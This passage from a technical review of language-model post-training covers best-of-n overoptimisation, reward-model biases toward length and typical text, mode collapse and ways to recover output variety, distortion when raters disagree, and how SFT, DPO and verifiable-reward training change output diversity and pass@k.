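The second term shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include the rare outputs to which the target model assigns high probability. The first term grows because best-of-n can make any output up to n times as likely as it was under the reference model, including outputs the reward model scores inaccurately. The best n balances the two terms. Sriraman and Block also prove that in the worst case no other way of choosing among sampled outputs does much better.

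In the example with the rare flaw, the best of 64 draws is flawed 0.6% of the time and the best of 10,000 is flawed 63% of the time. For the reward model that misranks about a third of pairs, the bound is useless because n · ε reaches 1 at n = 3. The bound covers the worst possible arrangement of errors, and errors scattered at random do much less harm.

The proposed remedy is to draw many outputs and return a random one from the top 1/M by reward, instead of the single best. No output then becomes much more than M times as likely as it was without selection, however many draws the developer makes. With M = 64, the share of flawed outputs stays near 0.6% even with 10,000 draws. Judged by the reward, the returned output beats a single ordinary draw in about 1 − 1/(2M) of comparisons, or just over 99% for M = 64. The developer still has to choose M, which is as hard as choosing the number of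 draws, n, in best-of-n sampling.

### What reward models mistake for quality

Bias towards length is the best-documented error in learned rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight lean towards longer answers in preference data. This bias is hard to correct because extra length sometimes improves an answer. In one study the paper reviews, two methods of removing the link between length and reward also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy, and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters had good reason to want a longer answer. Raters also reward flattery, and agreement with the user's existing beliefs is among the best predictors of whether people will prefer an answer.

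A reward model may also favour the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward rises with how likely a text is under one model relative to a panel of others. It finds this pattern for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose outputs are common in public preference data. A reward model trained on such data may score text partly by its resemblance to those outputs.

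### A preference for the typical

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that a similar bias among human raters is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters carry this typicality bias into their judgments, the reward is no longer quality q alone but

r(y) = q(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

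where α is the weight raters give to typicality, measured by how likely the reference model finds the text. Substituting this reward into the tilted distribution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( q(y)/β )

Without the bias, the exponent on π_ref would be 1. The bias raises it, so among outputs of equal quality, training produces a power distribution sharpened towards those that were already likely. If α equals β, starting odds of 9 to 1 between two equally good answers become 81 to 1. A perfectly accurate reward model doesn't prevent this, since it would also predict the raters' bias accurately. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collecting more preference data doesn't remove the effect.

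The bias also reduces the gain in quality. In the story of the boy and his dog, the tilt with β = 1 raised the probability of the good ending from 10% to 45%, but with α = 0.5 it rises to only 21%. A rare output now overtakes a common one only if its lead in quality exceeds (α + β) times the logarithm of the starting odds. Lowering β can't bring that threshold below α · ln 9, or about 1.1 points here. If the good ending were only 1 point better than the dull one, instead of 2, its probability would fall from 10% to 9% with β = 1, and would fall further as β decreased.

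*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that addressed the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with typicality measured by Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that led the other by one standard deviation in typicality was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

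That is a clear, moderate effect, but it may not all be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation and grammar, and better-written text is often more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so any test of a preference for novelty must compare texts of equal value. Matching answers on correctness controls for only part of that value.

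The test also used the average log-probability per token, while the theorem's formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.57/200 on the total. The exponent is then 1.03 with β = 0.1, which would hardly matter, but 1.29 with β = 0.01 and 3.85 with β = 0.001. So the measured bias could cause severe mode collapse when the penalty is very weak, but probably not when it is moderate. The bias is also not the only cause of collapse, since models can lose variety in training even when every right answer earns the same reward.

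Developers often use language models as raters, and these may share the preferences of the models they rate. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites earlier work in which models that seemed to prefer their own writing turned out to prefer any text they found easy to predict. More reassuringly, it found that training after the base-model stage made models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable text when judging.

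### Asking for several answers at once

If fine-tuning had erased the less typical answers, no prompt could bring them back. Zhang and colleagues tried to elicit them with a method called Verbalized Sampling, which replaces "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and the probability of each. They reasoned that a model that has collapsed onto its most typical response will still produce varied jokes when asked for a set, because the most typical response to that request is a varied set.

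The method was tested on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The table compares it with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list of five. The first three rows show how much the outputs vary in meaning, from 0 to 100, and the last three show people's ratings of how different two outputs were, from 1 to 4.

| Task and measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
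|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, measured variety | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, measured variety | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, measured variety | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Measured variety was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with requests for one answer at a time. Average quality on poems, as scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hardly changed (from 61.9 to 61.0), although GPT-4.1's score dropped from 68.6 to 63.7. Versions that had the model reason first, or spread the request over several turns, raised both average quality and variety.

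The most direct evidence that variety survives fine-tuning comes from Tülu 3 70B. Its base model had a variety score of 22.5. After DPO, the model scored 5.3 when asked for one answer at a time. With Verbalized Sampling, the same fine-tuned model scored about 15, two thirds of the base model's score.

The probabilities may contribute little. In the table, the plain list accounts for 59% to 89% of the gain in measured variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a prompt that just asks for as many valid answers as possible. Its measure is the total quality score of all the distinct answers, divided by the highest possible total. On open-ended questions with 50 answers each, the simple prompt scored 10.0% with Llama 8B and 11.0% with GPT-4o. Adding probabilities to that prompt lowered the scores to 9.2% and 8.7%, and the original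 Verbalized Sampling prompt scored 9.1% and 7.3%. On easier questions with a fixed set of answers, adding probabilities improved Llama's score slightly but lowered GPT-4o's.

*Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) is even less favourable to Verbalized Sampling. With GPT-5-mini on writing prompts, Verbalized Sampling scored 4.69 for variety and asking directly 4.96, a difference well within the spread of the results. The paper's own keyword-based method reached 6.16 with slightly higher quality, so GPT-5-mini could produce more varied output than either of the other methods obtained.

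*Gacha Decoding* (2026) points out that a plain list lets the model avoid repeating answers, because the earlier ones are in its context when it writes the later ones. This explains much of the gain without assuming that the model has retained a distribution from pretraining.

Stated probabilities seem useful for matching real frequencies. Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state and compared the answers with how often each state appeared as an answer in a large web corpus. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence was 0.54 when it was asked for one state at a time, 0.44 when asked for a list and 0.14 when asked to state probabilities. But a model may simply have learned which states people mention most, and the researchers describe the test as a proof of concept.

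Whichever prompt works best, fine-tuned models can still write many things that they almost never produce by default, so much of the lost variety is suppressed rather than erased. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) instead put some of the base model's original layers back into the fine-tuned model. This made answers more varied while keeping them accurate, and it helped even when combined with Verbalized Sampling. This result is weaker evidence that the fine-tuned model had kept the variety, because the restored layers could have reintroduced it.

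Recovering variety this way can lower quality. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of a set of real user prompts, choosing among 18 models at random. When they asked for one answer at a time, about 14 of the 50 were distinct and the average quality score was 4.9. When they asked for all the answers together, about 28 were distinct and the average score was 3.7. Answers requested together were also shorter, and those later in a list tended to be worse. A reward model assigned the quality scores, so its biases could explain part of the drop.

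### When raters disagree

So far, "true quality" has meant one thing for everyone. In practice, a developer pools comparisons from many people and fits a single reward to them, as if they all came from one person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, examine how well the resulting model serves the actual people on average. They assume that each person assigns every output a utility u between 0 and 1 and prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

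σ( c · (u(y₁) − u(y₂)) )

A larger c means that people pick the output they value more with greater consistency.

Suppose 60 readers out of 100 slightly prefer a sad ending to a happy one, with utilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The other 40 love the happy ending (utility 1) and get nothing from the sad one (utility 0). Average utility is 0.70 for the happy ending and 0.36 for the sad one. If c, which sets how consistently readers choose the ending they prefer, is 5, the happy ending wins 62% of comparisons, because the 60 readers are nearly indifferent and often choose it. If c = 50, they almost always choose the sad ending, which then wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. When choices are this consistent, the comparisons reveal little about how strong each reader's preference is.

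In this example, the best ending has almost twice the average utility of the winner. Gölz and colleagues call the worst such ratio, over all possible populations, the *distortion* of a training method. They prove that when each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) · (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

Even with the best method, the highest possible average utility could be 1.08 times what people actually get for c = 1, and 2.5 times for c = 5. In the second case, people would get only 40% of the average utility they might have had. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because two populations with different needs can produce identical comparisons.

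*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound. It drops the single reward and looks for a distribution of outputs that no permitted alternative would beat in more than half of comparisons. When c is large, RLHF and DPO have at least about twice that distortion, even with no limit on how far the model can move from the reference model. With a limit on the KL divergence from the reference, their distortion can grow exponentially with c.

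*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential result to a mismatch between the outputs that people compared and the outputs that the reference model produces. When raters disagree, an output's fitted reward depends on which other outputs it was compared with, so unrepresentative comparisons can give a misleading ranking. If the comparisons come from the reference model itself, RLHF with capped rewards has a distortion proportional to c, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. This is a good reason to collect preferences on a model's own outputs instead of reusing an old dataset.

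All these bounds describe the worst case for a model that gives everyone the same distribution of outputs. A model that knows something about its user can do better. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the example of two equally common types of user, each of whom values only one of two responses. Any fixed policy has an average utility of 0.5, while one that recognises the type can reach 1. Their algorithm learns a policy for many overlapping groups at once from a single comparison per person. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the group got about 93% of the utility that the best single policy for it could have provided, up from 78%. However, the test had far fewer options than the range of stories a language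 model can write, and the method only helps if the groups a developer can observe differ in what they like.

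## Quality and variety traced through the stages of training

Researchers separate the effects of SFT, preference fine-tuning and verifiable rewards by comparing *checkpoints*, the copies of a model saved after each stage.

### An early comparison of SFT and RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, using GPT-4 to judge the outputs against reference summaries. RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which the training hadn't covered. Best-of-16 beat both. On instruction-following models from an earlier project, RLHF did best. It also held up much better than SFT on multi-step requests, which were the least like its training data.

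The test of variety used 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, generated at a temperature of 1. Summaries of the same post were much more alike after RLHF than after SFT, in both wording and meaning, though they contradicted each other about as often. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Best-of-16 used the same reward model without making summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model alone can't explain that change.

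In these tests, a heavier KL penalty lowered both quality and variety, although it should have preserved more variety. Like the two-number test described earlier, this result suggests that training didn't reach the tilted distribution.

The finding about variety applies only to summaries. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, perhaps because their measures suit short outputs better than long ones. They also started from the SFT model, so they couldn't measure how much variety SFT itself had removed.

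### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, went back to the base model. They used Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage, and compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters. Apart from the base model itself, these belong to three lines of training:

- Think models write out their reasoning before answering. Their SFT used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed.
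- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. DPO and reinforcement learning again followed.
- RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with different rewards for different versions.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, mathematics, common misconceptions, general requests, stories and contested topics. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any written-out reasoning. (The low temperature cost the base model about 11% of its variety of meaning, which is small next to the losses from training.) Their main measure turns each answer into a list of numbers e and calculates

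D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers

D is 0 when all the answers have the same meaning and rises as they differ more. The Vendi Score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, here between 1 and 16.

### Where the variety went

The table shows how much variety of meaning each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

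| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's SFT restored some of the variety that Think's SFT had removed. It began from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had 38% of the base model's variety, and ended at 62%. Both stages used the same method, but Think's examples came from two models and Instruct's were a broader mixture, so the difference probably lies in the examples.

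DPO also had unequal effects, removing 23 of the 62 points remaining in the Instruct line but only 4 of the 38 remaining in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has narrowed, DPO has little contrast to train on, because the preferred and rejected answers both resemble the model's usual one. This is plausible, but the two lines also differed in preference pairs, starting point and answer format, so the study can't isolate the effect of the data.

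RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model. However, most of the RL-Zero models had barely improved, which makes variety easier to preserve. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, most of the RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The main exception is a version trained for longer on code, whose success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its outputs as a whole were slightly more varied than the base model's.

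The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, DPO raised Instruct's variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37. Think lost the most variety on questions about contested topics and common misconceptions, where its answers varied nearly 80% less in meaning than the base model's. That is worrying if the lost answers expressed legitimate points of view, but the measure can't show which views disappeared.

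In stories, Think's score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Anyone who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that training made the stories far more varied.

The researchers also tested whether writing out reasoning caused the narrowing, by making the Think models answer directly. On maths and programming problems, the answers became less accurate and no more varied. Summaries did become more varied, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that removing the reasoning restores variety on no task. Variety doubled for summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and roughly doubled for two sets of news articles. But win rates against reference summaries fell sharply, from 98% to 50% on one news set, so much of the extra variety may have come from bad summaries.

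In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) found a similar sequence in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. They asked the models for random choices, such as a digit or a die roll, in 100 phrasings. The base models' most likely answers depended heavily on the phrasing. After SFT, nearly every phrasing produced the same distribution, and it closely matched one that the base model already gave for some phrasing. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated probability on that distribution's most likely answers. This looks like sharpening, although the pattern was less clear when the model had 500 numbers to choose from.

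### What each stage did for quality

The Olmo 3 checkpoints also help separate the effect of preference fine-tuning on quality from that of SFT. The table gives each checkpoint's win rate against the base model, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The last column estimates how often the DPO checkpoint would beat the SFT checkpoint before it.

| Task | Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | DPO against SFT (estimate) |
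|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | Think | 84.3% | 95.2% | 83.9% | 79% |
| General requests | Instruct | 48.7% | 73.9% | 66.3% | 75% |
| Contested topics | Think | 92.5% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 64% |
| Contested topics | Instruct | 84.0% | 93.1% | 91.0% | 72% |
| Stories | Think | 96.8% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 62% |
| Stories | Instruct | 93.1% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 70% |

DPO raised the win rate in all six rows, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then lowered it in five. The drops aren't surprising, since rewarding correct sums and working programs does little to train a model to write better stories.

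Quality and variety conflict most sharply in the stories. Both finished models beat the base model 97.3% of the time, while the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Most of both changes came with SFT, after which the win rates were already 93% and 97% and the effective number of stories was about 3.

Since best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n+1), a win rate of w corresponds to

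n = w / (1 − w)

A 97% win rate is therefore what you would get by picking the best of about 32 stories from the base model. The measured rate of 97.3% corresponds to the best of 36, but with 500 prompts, the range within one standard error is about 28 to 50.

This conversion assumes that the judge ranks stories consistently, never declares a tie, and also picks the best of the n stories. It also equates the two methods only by win rate. Best-of-32 selects from stories the base model wrote, whereas SFT can teach a model to write stories that the base model would almost never produce.

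The base model may also be a weak baseline, since it often doesn't respond to a prompt as a request. Suppose 90% of its outputs weren't stories. A model that always wrote a story, but no better than the base model's actual stories, would win those 90% of comparisons and half of the rest. Its win rate would be 95%, equivalent to best-of-19, without any improvement in the writing.

Comparing DPO with SFT largely avoids this problem, because both checkpoints answer requests. If one checkpoint is equivalent to best-of-a and another to best-of-b, the first should beat the second a/(a + b) of the time. For Instruct's stories, SFT is equivalent to about best-of-13 and DPO to about best-of-31, so DPO should win about 70% of the time, as shown in the table. The estimates of 62% to 79% correspond to picking the best of roughly two to four outputs from the SFT model. By this judge's standard, preference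 fine-tuning did lift outputs above the SFT model's median, though by much less than one might infer from the 97%.

DPO improved summaries of news articles but not of Reddit posts. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, Instruct's win rate against the reference summaries rose from 20% after SFT to 95% after DPO, while its variety of meaning fell by two thirds. On Reddit posts, variety fell by a quarter and the win rate slipped from 72% to 70%, so a loss of variety does not always come with better outputs.

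### Removed errors and lost alternatives

Some of the lost variety consists of errors that are better removed. If a model gives ten different wrong answers to a sum and training removes them, its outputs become less varied but more useful. To allow for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones, on tasks where answers can be checked automatically. A fall in variety among the correct answers is real narrowing, and they attribute the rest of the overall fall to the removal of errors.

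The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and MBPP is a set of short programming problems.

| Task | All answers, base | All answers, Instruct | Correct only, base | Correct only, Instruct | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
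| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

The last column divides the fall in variety among correct answers by the fall among all answers. The paper's text reports somewhat lower shares for IFEval (83%) and mathematics (57% to 64%). For MBPP, the text attributes 38% of the loss to real narrowing, but the paper's detailed figures give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. The 38% appears to be the share due to removed errors.

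On most of these tasks, most of the lost variety was among correct answers. HumanEval is the exception, but its figure is shaky because it relies on very few correct programs. The base model solved only 14% of those problems, about 23, at least once in 16 attempts.

Shypula and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reach a more favourable verdict on preference fine-tuning. As Karouzos and colleagues summarise it, preference-tuned models keep more variety among high-quality outputs. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a measure of variety can treat bad outputs in several ways. The HumanEval results give opposite verdicts depending on that choice:

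| Measure | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between any two programs | 0.411 | 0.093 |
| Average difference between two working programs | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Average over all pairs, counting a pair as zero unless both programs work | at most about 0.002 | about 0.06 |

The base model is over four times as varied as Instruct by the measure in the top row. The bottom row multiplies the difference between working programs by the chance that both programs in a pair work. That chance is at most 1.6% for the base model and about 66% for Instruct, so Instruct is roughly 30 times as varied by this second measure.

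The bottom row matters most to a programmer who wants several working solutions to choose from. The middle row is better for judging whether training removed good alternatives the model used to find. The reversal also depends on the base model being very unreliable. On IFEval, where the base model already succeeded 45% of the time, the same calculation can't show which model is ahead.

### How the examples set the range

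Instruct's partial recovery during SFT suggests a model's variety moves towards that of its training examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, published in September 2026, tests this with human data. It calculates the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, then divides the model's figure by the human figure. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than people.

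The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four had typical ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. However, very small datasets could move the ratio further from 1. The model that started closest to 1 saw its ratio rise to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

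In a second experiment, the models learned from people's solutions to programming problems, and the measure was how similar two programs were in structure. This time both Gemma models started out too uniform and both Qwen models too varied. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level, so *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* concludes that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. The paper also proves that, if C is the chance of a match,

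| C(data) − C(model) | ≤ √D(data ‖ model)

The divergence on the right is the forward KL, which SFT reduces. If it falls to 0.01 nats, the two chances of a match can differ by at most 0.1. By the same reasoning, SFT can cause collapse, since a model that closely matches narrow examples must become narrow too. Matching people's variety doesn't indicate better quality, since even a perfect imitator stays at the median.

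In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested the role of data more cleanly than the Olmo 3 comparison allows. They fine-tuned a model with 2.5 billion parameters on sets of about 200,000 short stories that differed only in variety, covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary SFT, training on a narrower set left the model with a narrower range of topics.

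Narrow examples can nevertheless produce very high win rates. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), by the same three researchers as the Olmo 3 comparison, found this with Llama-3.1-8B, a base model. The goal was to produce good summaries of news articles, but human preferences were available only for summaries of Reddit posts. One solution was to have a larger model summarize the news articles. SFT used these summaries as examples, and preference methods treated them as better than the original human-written summaries.

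SFT on Reddit data alone won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries of news articles, and adding DPO on Reddit preferences raised this to 58%. SFT on the larger model's summaries won 83%. But models trained on those summaries with DPO and similar methods scored only 0.07 to 0.08 for variety of meaning, compared with 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data. Their summaries also repeated the larger model's patterns, which a judge who reads one summary at a time cannot notice. About 10% used a stock structure that opened with "The article discusses", similar to the rate in the larger model's own summaries, compared with only 0.2% of the human ones.

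The training method mattered as well as the data. When every stage used Reddit data, DPO cut variety from 0.46 to 0.24. Training a reward model on the larger model's summaries and then applying GRPO gave a win rate of 80% and variety of 0.25. That win rate was three points lower than with SFT on the same summaries, but variety was about three times as high as with DPO on them.

### Keeping the base model's range of ideas

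Better examples would help, but a developer may not be able to collect instruction data as varied as the web. Springer and colleagues try to take the choice of subject from pretraining and only the style of the answer from fine-tuning. If z describes what an answer to prompt x is about, their target is

P(y | x) = Σ P_pretrained(z | x) · P_fine-tuned(y | x, z)

During pretraining, short tags before each passage describe its topic, setting, characters and so on. During SFT, each example answer also has tags, but the training loss excludes nearly all of them, so the model learns how to answer without learning which subjects the examples favour. When someone asks for a story, the model first generates tags, such as a location in Baghdad and a character's name, and then writes a story that fits them.

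The researchers tested the method by asking for stories that begin "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story's genre, location, main character's name and five other features, and the researchers measured how widely the labels varied.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with tags | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
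| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The largest model averaged 62.3% on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.4% for ordinary SFT. Its stories were also much more varied at the same level of judged quality. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model skipped the tags before writing, which suggests that it had kept the range of ideas but needed the tags to use it.

The method could matter more for larger models, if it works on them. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, Springer and colleagues found that bigger base models wrote more varied stories, while bigger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones, probably because larger models fit the narrow examples more closely. However, the method requires a developer to tag the pretraining data, so it can't repair an existing model. The experiments also stopped at SFT. A preference stage that rewarded familiar stories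 could still narrow the choice of tags, unless the developer shielded the tags from that training too.

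## Repeated attempts at tasks with checkable answers

Software can check answers in mathematics and programming, which allows a more direct test of whether training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. Win rates and measures of variety can't settle this question. Training has added a solution if the trained model solves a problem that the base model fails however often it tries, but it has only made a solution more frequent if the base model already solved the problem once in 50 attempts.

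### Pass@k and the crossover

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has ten problems, and the base model solves each of them 5% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 90% on six problems and lowers it to zero on the other four.

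| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves far more problems than the base model. The base model overtakes it at 18 attempts, which researchers call the crossover, and solves nearly all of the problems within 100. To estimate the success rate for k attempts, researchers draw a larger number of attempts, n, per problem, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of the n would include at least one of them.

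Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a right answer beats a wrong one and all other comparisons are ties, a model with accuracy p′ has a win rate of 1/2 + (p′ − p)/2 against a model with accuracy p. Doubling accuracy from 10% to 20% gives a win rate of only 55%, because most comparisons are ties between two wrong answers.

### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that training with verifiable rewards makes known solutions more frequent without adding new ones. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The mathematics training started directly from base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the original models overtook them on every benchmark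 as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though this check covered only two problems. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's didn't close the gap, so less random sampling can't fully explain the lost solutions.

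Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model across the whole curve. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning stays within the base model's range. Reinforcement learning also doesn't use that range fully, since with all six algorithms tested, the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

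### How training loses solutions

None of this loss would occur at the optimum of the usual objective. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β) on every problem. With β = 0.22, the tuned model would solve about half the time a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time. No problem gets harder, so pass@k can't fall at any k. The crossover must come from training that doesn't reach this optimum, or from how training affects problems outside the training set. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with β = 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower.

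Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame much of the loss on how training allocates attempts. A typical recipe draws eight per problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts will be wrong 92% of the time, whereas 256 attempts would include at least one right answer 92% of the time. When every attempt is wrong, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. GRPO scores answers relative to others in the same group, so the model learns nothing from eight wrong ones.

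Most updates therefore go to problems that the model already solves fairly often. A problem with one success in eight attempts has an estimated pass@256 of practically 100%, so further training on it can't raise that figure. But the updates concentrate the model's probability on the approaches it already uses most, which can make rare solutions to other problems less likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) locates the damage in problems that the base model rarely solves, where the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it has sampled the right one.

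Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@256 fell from 79.7% before training to 75.2% after five epochs and 70.6% after twenty. Pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% over the last fifteen epochs, so stopping after five would have avoided about half of the pass@256 loss with almost no reduction in pass@1.

They then gave most of the training weight to problems with few or no successes. When all eight attempts fail, the update can only lower the probability of the wrong answers the model sampled, which shifts probability to answers it hasn't sampled. On OlympiadBench, this method raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%. Ordinary GRPO reached a slightly higher pass@1 of 39.6%. On the 2025 AIME, the new method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three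 problems out of 30.

### The same trade in agents that use tools

Pretraining data contains a great deal of mathematics and code, so a base model may have already seen many of the solutions. It contains far fewer examples of a model calling tools over several turns and reacting to the results, so post-training might add more there. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 pairs of open models, each consisting of a base model and its post-trained version. The models came from the Gemma-4, Ministral-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families and had 3 to 35 billion parameters.

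Each model made up to 128 attempts at every task in three benchmarks. In WebShop, a model searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a request. BFCL and ACEBench test whether a model can complete tasks by calling software functions. The researchers gave the base models a *harness*, which combined a simple system prompt with software that accepted loosely formatted tool calls. Across eight base models, the harness raised average pass@32 on BFCL from 15% to 49%, so formatting problems had caused much of their earlier failure.

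The largest reported gap was on WebShop, with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4. The table sorts the tasks by how the 128 attempts turned out.

| Outcome | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeded | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Some attempts succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| No attempt succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Training made the model completely reliable on about a quarter of the tasks, but the share it solved at least once fell from 87.6% to 56.0%. The base model overtook the finished model after only about three attempts per task. With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-4, the base model still hadn't overtaken the finished one after 128 attempts. Larger base models have more rare solutions for training to remove, and they find them in fewer attempts.

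### What the sharpening tax measures

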